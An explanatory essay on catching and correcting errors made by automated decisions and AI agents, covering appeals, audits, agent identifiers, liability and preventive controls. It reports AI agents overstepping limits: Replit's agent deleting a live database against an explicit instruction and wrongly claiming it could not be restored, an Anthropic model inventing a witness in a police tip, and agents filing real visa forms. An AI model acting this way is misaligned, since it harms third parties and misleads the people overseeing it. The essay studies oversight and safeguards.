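Suppose a review costs £10. If a person checks every refusal, 5% of refusals are wrong, and the reviewer corrects 80% of those, then p is 4% and a review pays for itself only when a mistake costs more than £250. If the person checks only appeals, p is higher because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. In the middle row of the earlier table, reviewers reversed 27% of appeals, which makes a review worthwhile for any loss above about £38, such as a disputed £40 refund.

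| Decision | What a mistake can cost | Process the test supports |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a £40 refund | £40 and some irritation | Automatic check, with a human review on request |
| Refusing a flat | A home, moving costs, weeks of searching | Automatic check of every refusal; a human answers appeals before the flat goes |
| Suspending a courier's account | The courier's whole income | Human decision first, unless there is an urgent danger |
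| Ending rehabilitation or subsistence benefits | Health, food or rent | Human decision first, with payments continuing during an appeal |

The table doesn't fully show the formula's limits. Money is a poor measure of some losses, and £250 matters much more to a tenant with no savings than to the agency. The value of p also varies, since the same review may pass the test at an organisation with good records and fail it at one without them.

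### Correcting mistakes that nobody appeals

An organisation can estimate its error rate by drawing a random sample of refusals, appealed or not, and having someone independent decide each case again from the original documents. The HHS Office of Inspector General did this on a larger scale for 15 insurers. With 300 files and an error rate of about 5%, the estimate would be accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points. At half an hour per file, the review would take 150 hours. Getting organisations to do this is difficult. The federal auditors had the authority to demand the insurers' files, but nobody routinely has that role for letting agencies, and an agency that finds a high error rate has created evidence against itself. A regulator could require audits for organisations that make more than a certain number of decisions, and lower fines for those that correct errors promptly.

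Reopening similar decisions after a successful appeal can correct more errors than any improvement to the appeals themselves. Suppose one successful appeal reveals that agents matched debts by name alone, and that this caused 3,000 of the 5,000 wrong refusals. If the company can find and correct all 3,000, and appeals fix 8% of the other 2,000, it corrects 3,160 refusals, compared with 400 through appeals alone. When the auditors asked for the file on a single denied payment of $108, the insurer discovered that its software had chosen the wrong taxpayer number, and that the same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests. In 2020, Australia agreed to refund about 470,000 Robodebt debts, including those of people who had never complained.

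A company can do this only if it can search all its records by the field that settled the appeal. Some of the people it then contacts will have found another flat and won't care, but others may still be losing flats because of the same debt.

Companies that are reluctant to look for errors may need outside pressure. Collective complaints help because one organisation can pay for lawyers and experts that no single tenant could afford, and can demand information about the whole system. The Uber fine began with a collective complaint. In the Minnesota case, the federal district court refused to limit disclosure to the patients named in the lawsuit, because they are suing on behalf of everyone in the same position.

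What a group can do on other people's behalf depends on the country. The GDPR lets people ask a non-profit organisation to complain for them, and lets member states allow such organisations to act without being asked. The EU's Representative Actions Directive also allows approved consumer bodies to seek court orders and compensation. The UK has not allowed non-profits to act unasked, and in *Lloyd v Google* (2021) its Supreme Court blocked a data protection claim on behalf of millions of iPhone users because the claimant had not shown what each of them had lost. A court can forbid a practice, such as matching debts by name, without calculating anyone's loss, but tenants who have already lost a flat would still have to prove their own claims.

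## Errors that reach people outside the transaction or cannot be undone

An appeal needs an organisation that made a decision, a person who knows about it, and a result that somebody can still change. The refused tenant has all three, though only for a few days. But agents also write to strangers, act in their users' names and delete things. The people harmed by these actions may have nobody to appeal to or no way to recover what they lost.

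### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and later applied for the reduction. Air Canada refused because its policy, which was on a page linked from the chatbot's answer, didn't allow claims after travel.

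In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims, over what its chatbot had told them. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's statements. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a "remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt received C$812.02, including interest and fees.

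Moffatt's own screenshot of the conversation was the record that decided the case. The airline gave the tribunal no evidence about how the chatbot worked. The case was otherwise easy, because Moffatt knew which company to complain to and money could compensate for the loss. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and any other customer who had received the same answer and not complained got nothing from it.

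### Replit's coding agent

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the coding-tools company Replit. He had told the agent not to make any more changes without his permission, but it then ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

Lemkin published screenshots of the conversation, which contained the instruction and the agent's later admission that it had ignored the instruction. The agent also wrote that the deletion could not be reversed, but Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he would have lost the data for good, so a company should check its backups, rather than ask the agent, to find out what it can restore.

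Lemkin could complain to Replit, and he had a large audience on social media. The company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, offered a refund and announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones. A less prominent customer might have waited longer for an answer.

The executives in the database were not involved, and the loss of a business contact list probably did them no harm. Tenants would have more at stake if a letting agency's AI agent deleted the records of their deposits. Under the GDPR, accidental destruction of personal data is a data breach. The agency would normally have to report it to the regulator within 72 hours, but would have to tell the tenants only if the risk to them was high.

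### The Philadelphia tip

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test in which one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, invented example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carried them out. One page was from a website where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form and wrote that it had seen "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the website gave no description of the killer. The model asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty.

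Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) classes the tip among the sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted. The model's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions, but Anthropic admits that they "did not rule out form submissions" (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026).

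The police website had stored the false tip with its time, 11:27 p.m., and Anthropic could later reproduce the wording, but neither the police nor Anthropic had a reason to check their records. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic contacted them, and then found it in their own records, marked as spam. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and alerted the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. (Anthropic dates the alert to 8 October.) The police called the delay "unacceptable".

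Anthropic also briefed the White House. The police have not disclosed which murder the tip concerned, so unless they have told the victim's family privately, the family doesn't know that an AI invented a witness in their case. The family would also have no procedure to use, because they are not Anthropic's customers and Anthropic made no decision about them. The same would be true of a passer-by whom detectives had questioned because of the tip.

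Nothing had to be undone, because the tip never reached an investigator. Anthropic says this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact, which is a fair description. But the outcome depended on the recipient's spam filter, and ABC News notes that officials did not explain why the tip went to spam. If detectives had followed up, nobody could have given them back their time or undone a visit to an innocent person's home.

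Besides the tip, Anthropic's agents mistakenly submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August, after the practice versions of the website failed to load (Cross, 2026, *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*). Cross reports that a White House task force responded by telling AI companies to disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) also reports that the White House now requires disclosure. Public bodies should therefore learn of such errors sooner, but the requirement doesn't oblige anyone to tell a private person.

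### How a stranger could trace an agent

The Philadelphia police learned where the tip came from only because Anthropic told them. Tracing an anonymous web form submission usually starts with the sender's internet address. That address often leads to a cloud company with thousands of customers, which won't name one of them without a court order, and few private individuals would get any further.

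*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers that an agent would present to the people and systems it deals with. An identifier could link to information about the agent and whoever is responsible for it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) discusses ways to tie an agent to a legally responsible person, report incidents and reverse an agent's actions.

An identifier that anybody could copy would be useless, so it needs a digital signature. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) describes how to add one by extending the protocols that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. It uses three signed credentials. Maria, who is using a personal agent to look for a flat, might have these:

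| Credential | What it establishes | Maria's version |
|---|---|---|
| User's identity token | Who the user is, according to an identity provider | This user is Maria |
| Agent's identity token | Which agent this is and who runs it | Agent 5521, run by Example Software |
| Delegation token | What the user has allowed the agent to do, and for how long | Agent 5521 may enquire about flats until 31 January but may not sign a lease |

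A landlord's software would check the signatures, the expiry date and whether the agent's permission covers the message. If the agent tried to sign a lease, the software could reject it. If the agent sent forty messages in a night, the landlord could give its number to the operator, who could find the run in the logs and stop it.

The operator of an AI agent needs a contact point that accepts complaints from people who aren't its customers. Networks that hold blocks of internet addresses in Europe already have to publish a contact for reports of abuse, and agent operators could do the same. Whoever answers must be able to preserve the agent's log, because otherwise the company may delete it before the complaint reaches someone who can.

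Nian and colleagues point out that delegation tokens establish who had permission to act, but that tracing who caused an outcome through a chain of agents remains largely unsolved. Suppose Maria's agent reads a webpage with hidden instructions and, as a result, sends the landlord an insult. The token would correctly show that Maria had allowed the agent to write to landlords, but it would wrongly suggest that she was responsible for the insult. The responsibility fields in the agent's log would have to record what caused it.

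Identifiers would also have been little help to the Philadelphia police unless the website checked them automatically, because nobody traces a message that looks like ordinary spam. If the form had rejected or marked submissions from signed agents, the police could have called Anthropic the next morning.

### Adoption and privacy

Shops and payment companies have moved fastest, probably because they need to know who will pay. In 2025, Google and Visa announced protocols that use signed credentials to show that an agent has its user's permission to buy something. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests to websites, and the internet company Cloudflare can check such signatures for the sites it protects.

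Most agents are harder to recognise. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, examined 30 prominent agents and found that most had no documented practice of telling other people they were AI. International guidance from July 2026 includes traceable identity in its principles for managing agents, but an accompanying research agenda still lists the infrastructure to identify and authenticate them as a research priority. The EU's rules on disclosing agents to third parties may speed up this work, although a line of text such as "I am an AI agent" is much easier to add than a signature that authenticates the agent.

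The main objection to identifiers is that they could expose users. If Maria's agent presents the same number everywhere, a landlord, a clinic and a trade union could combine their records and learn a great deal about her. Some people also have good reasons to stay anonymous. The Philadelphia form accepted a tip without a name, presumably because witnesses to a murder may be afraid. A frightened witness might well use an agent to write such a tip.

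A partial solution is to identify the agent without naming its user. Anybody can report a car by its number plate, but the public can't use the plate to look up the owner. Maria's agent could show each website a different number, and only the operator would know that they all belong to her. The operator could disclose her name when a court ordered it to. Sign-in protocols already support separate numbers for separate sites. But Maria would have to trust the operator, which would hold a record of everything her agent did, and a promise to wait for a court order would not reassure a witness who fears the police.

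Operators can also easily evade the system by running an agent without an identifier. Websites could block unsigned traffic, but that would also block some people, especially those who use privacy tools. I think the best compromise is to require identifiers from commercial operators and leave anonymous channels open to people. Criminals would ignore the requirement, but Anthropic, which reported its own mistake, would presumably comply.

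### Who answers for an agent's contracts

A victim who traces an agent knows whom to approach, but may still not know whether that person is liable. The law is clearest for contracts. Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which programs can form a contract even if nobody was aware of what they did. The Act calls such a program an "electronic agent", but its official comments describe it as a tool of whoever uses it. The comments also mention that future programs might act autonomously, and leave courts to decide how the law should treat them.

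The Act lets people undo some of their own mistakes. Suppose Maria orders a removal van through a hire company's electronic agent and types 10 when she means 1. If the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she can cancel the order if she promptly tells the company, follows its reasonable instructions about returning anything she received, and does not benefit from the order.

This rule covers only an error "made by the individual". If Maria types 1 and the company's agent books ten vans, or if her own agent orders ten, she has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake or on the contract's cancellation terms. The law of mistake is most useful when the other side knew, or should have known, that something was wrong. Maria would have a good argument if the order was for ten vans to move a one-bedroom flat, because that looks odd, but she would probably have to pay for a single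 van booked on the wrong day, since the company would have no reason to suspect an error.

The UN's commercial law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to perform them. However, the other party can't rely on an action if that party knew, or should have known, that the user could not reasonably have expected it. Unlike the American provision on slips, this rule covers errors by the system itself. It would help with the ten vans but not with the wrong day. The Model Law has no effect until a country enacts it.

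It is hard to decide what the other party "knew" if that party is also a machine. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange let a trading program sell ether at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades, and Singapore's Court of Appeal held that it had no right to. The court looked at what the programmer knew, because the program followed fixed rules that he had written. Nobody writes the steps that an agent built on a language model follows, so a court would need to look elsewhere, perhaps at what the deployer knew about the agent's tendencies.

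### Is an agent its user's tool?

Outside contract law, courts have not settled who is responsible for an AI agent's actions. In the Air Canada case, the chatbot in effect counted as part of the company that ran it. Nair (2026), in *Europe Published Agent Disclosure Rules*, reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States, has treated an AI agent as a browser-like tool, which shifts responsibility to the user. Nair covers the ruling in one sentence and doesn't name the case, so this is weak evidence of how far the ruling goes.

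In March 2026 a federal judge in California provisionally ordered the AI company Perplexity to keep its shopping agent out of Amazon customers' accounts. The customers had given the agent access, but Amazon had not. Perplexity appealed. Amazon would have had a much weaker complaint against Perplexity if the agent were simply a customer's browser.

*Mobley v. Workday* shows another way to bring a claim against the provider. Derek Mobley, a rejected job applicant, sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen candidates. In 2024 a federal judge let the claim continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, in the ordinary legal sense, because they had delegated to it the task of rejecting people. A similar theory would let the refused tenant sue the software company as well as the letting agency, at least under an anti-discrimination law with similar wording.

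Treating the agent as a tool gives a stranger harmed by its error a definite person to sue, but it can be hard on the user. Maria chose to use an agent, but she can't inspect the model or foresee every message, and she may be unable to pay damages. The provider can do more to prevent the error and can insure against it. A sensible rule would let the stranger claim against either the user or the provider and leave those two to divide the cost.

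None of this would have helped much in Philadelphia. Contract law doesn't apply, since the police had agreed to nothing. A defamation claim needs a false statement about an identifiable person, and the tip identified nobody. False reporting crimes generally require somebody to know the report is false, and Anthropic apparently didn't know the tip existed until September. The police might have a claim in negligence, but courts compensate injury and damaged property more readily than wasted time or distress. The victim's family would have the same difficulty.

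### Stopping an act before it happens

Prevention matters more when no appeal can reverse an act and the law compensates poorly for the harm. The Philadelphia and Replit cases suggest two changes that should come before any of the usual safeguards. Anthropic gave its model a list of forbidden actions that left out forms. A list of permitted actions is safer because it blocks whatever its author forgot. Lemkin's instruction was clear, but it depended on the model obeying. Ordinary software that denied the agent access to the live database would have protected the data whether or not the model obeyed.

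**Confirmation** means that a person sees the exact message or command and approves it before the agent proceeds. It is slower than a software check, which takes milliseconds, and the person may be asleep. It also causes approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop reading them. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure doesn't prove fatigue, but it does mean that careful and careless users would have similar approval rates.

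The remedy is to ask less often. Anthropic also estimated in 2026 that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its service appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. On that estimate, an agent that takes 250 actions a day takes two that nobody can undo. Suppose 1% of those two are mistakes. The remaining figures are invented:

| What the person confirms | Time per day | Share of mistakes noticed | One mistake gets through every |
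|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0% | 50 days |
| All 250 actions, 10 seconds each | 42 minutes | 10% | 56 days |
| The 2 irreversible actions, 1 minute each | 2 minutes | 80% | 250 days |

Asking the person about every action takes 21 times as long and achieves almost nothing. But the third row holds only if the software can tell which actions are irreversible. A browser cannot distinguish a web form that searches a catalogue from one that reports a crime, so the software should also refer doubtful cases to the person.

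Delay gives somebody time to notice a mistake. Gmail can hold an email for up to 30 seconds so the sender can take it back, and British banks may hold a payment they suspect is fraudulent for up to 72 hours. A letting agency could hold each refusal for an hour while separate software compares the dates of birth. Without such a check, the tenant would get the same wrong email an hour later. Delay is dangerous for urgent messages, such as a report of a fire.

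Spending limits cap the loss even when nobody is watching the agent. The limit must cover the total as well as each payment, because an agent that may spend £100 at a time can lose £5,000 in 50 purchases. A limit will sometimes stop an agent from making a large purchase its user wanted. Limits on the number of actions work similarly for acts that don't involve money. If the agents had shared a limit of one form per website, it would have stopped most of the 20 visa applications, but not the single tip to the police.

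In **staged execution**, the agent works on a copy first, then on a small part of the real system, and then on the rest. Replit's separation of test and live databases is a simple version. Before a deletion, the software can also report what the command would do. A message such as "this will delete 2,400 records" is hard to approve by accident. Copies cost money to maintain and never match the original perfectly. A copy can also be unavailable, in which case the agent should stop. In the visa applications, the practice site failed to load and the agents went on to the real one.

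Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has since moved some of its tests offline and turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring works. Anthropic says that new tools blocked every disclosed action when it tried them. Those actions were easier to block because they were already known, and offline tests will reveal less about how a model behaves on the real web.

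Some acts can be made reversible instead. A database can keep deleted records for 30 days before erasing them permanently, provided the agent can't erase them sooner. This doesn't work for messages, because a police officer who has read an accusation can't be made to forget it. For reports to the police, the best rule is probably to let an agent write the draft but allow only a named person to send it. If a shop's agent matches a customer to an earlier theft, an employee would watch the recording and submit the report under their own name. This might take ten minutes, but the police would then have someone to question, and the customer could hold that person responsible.
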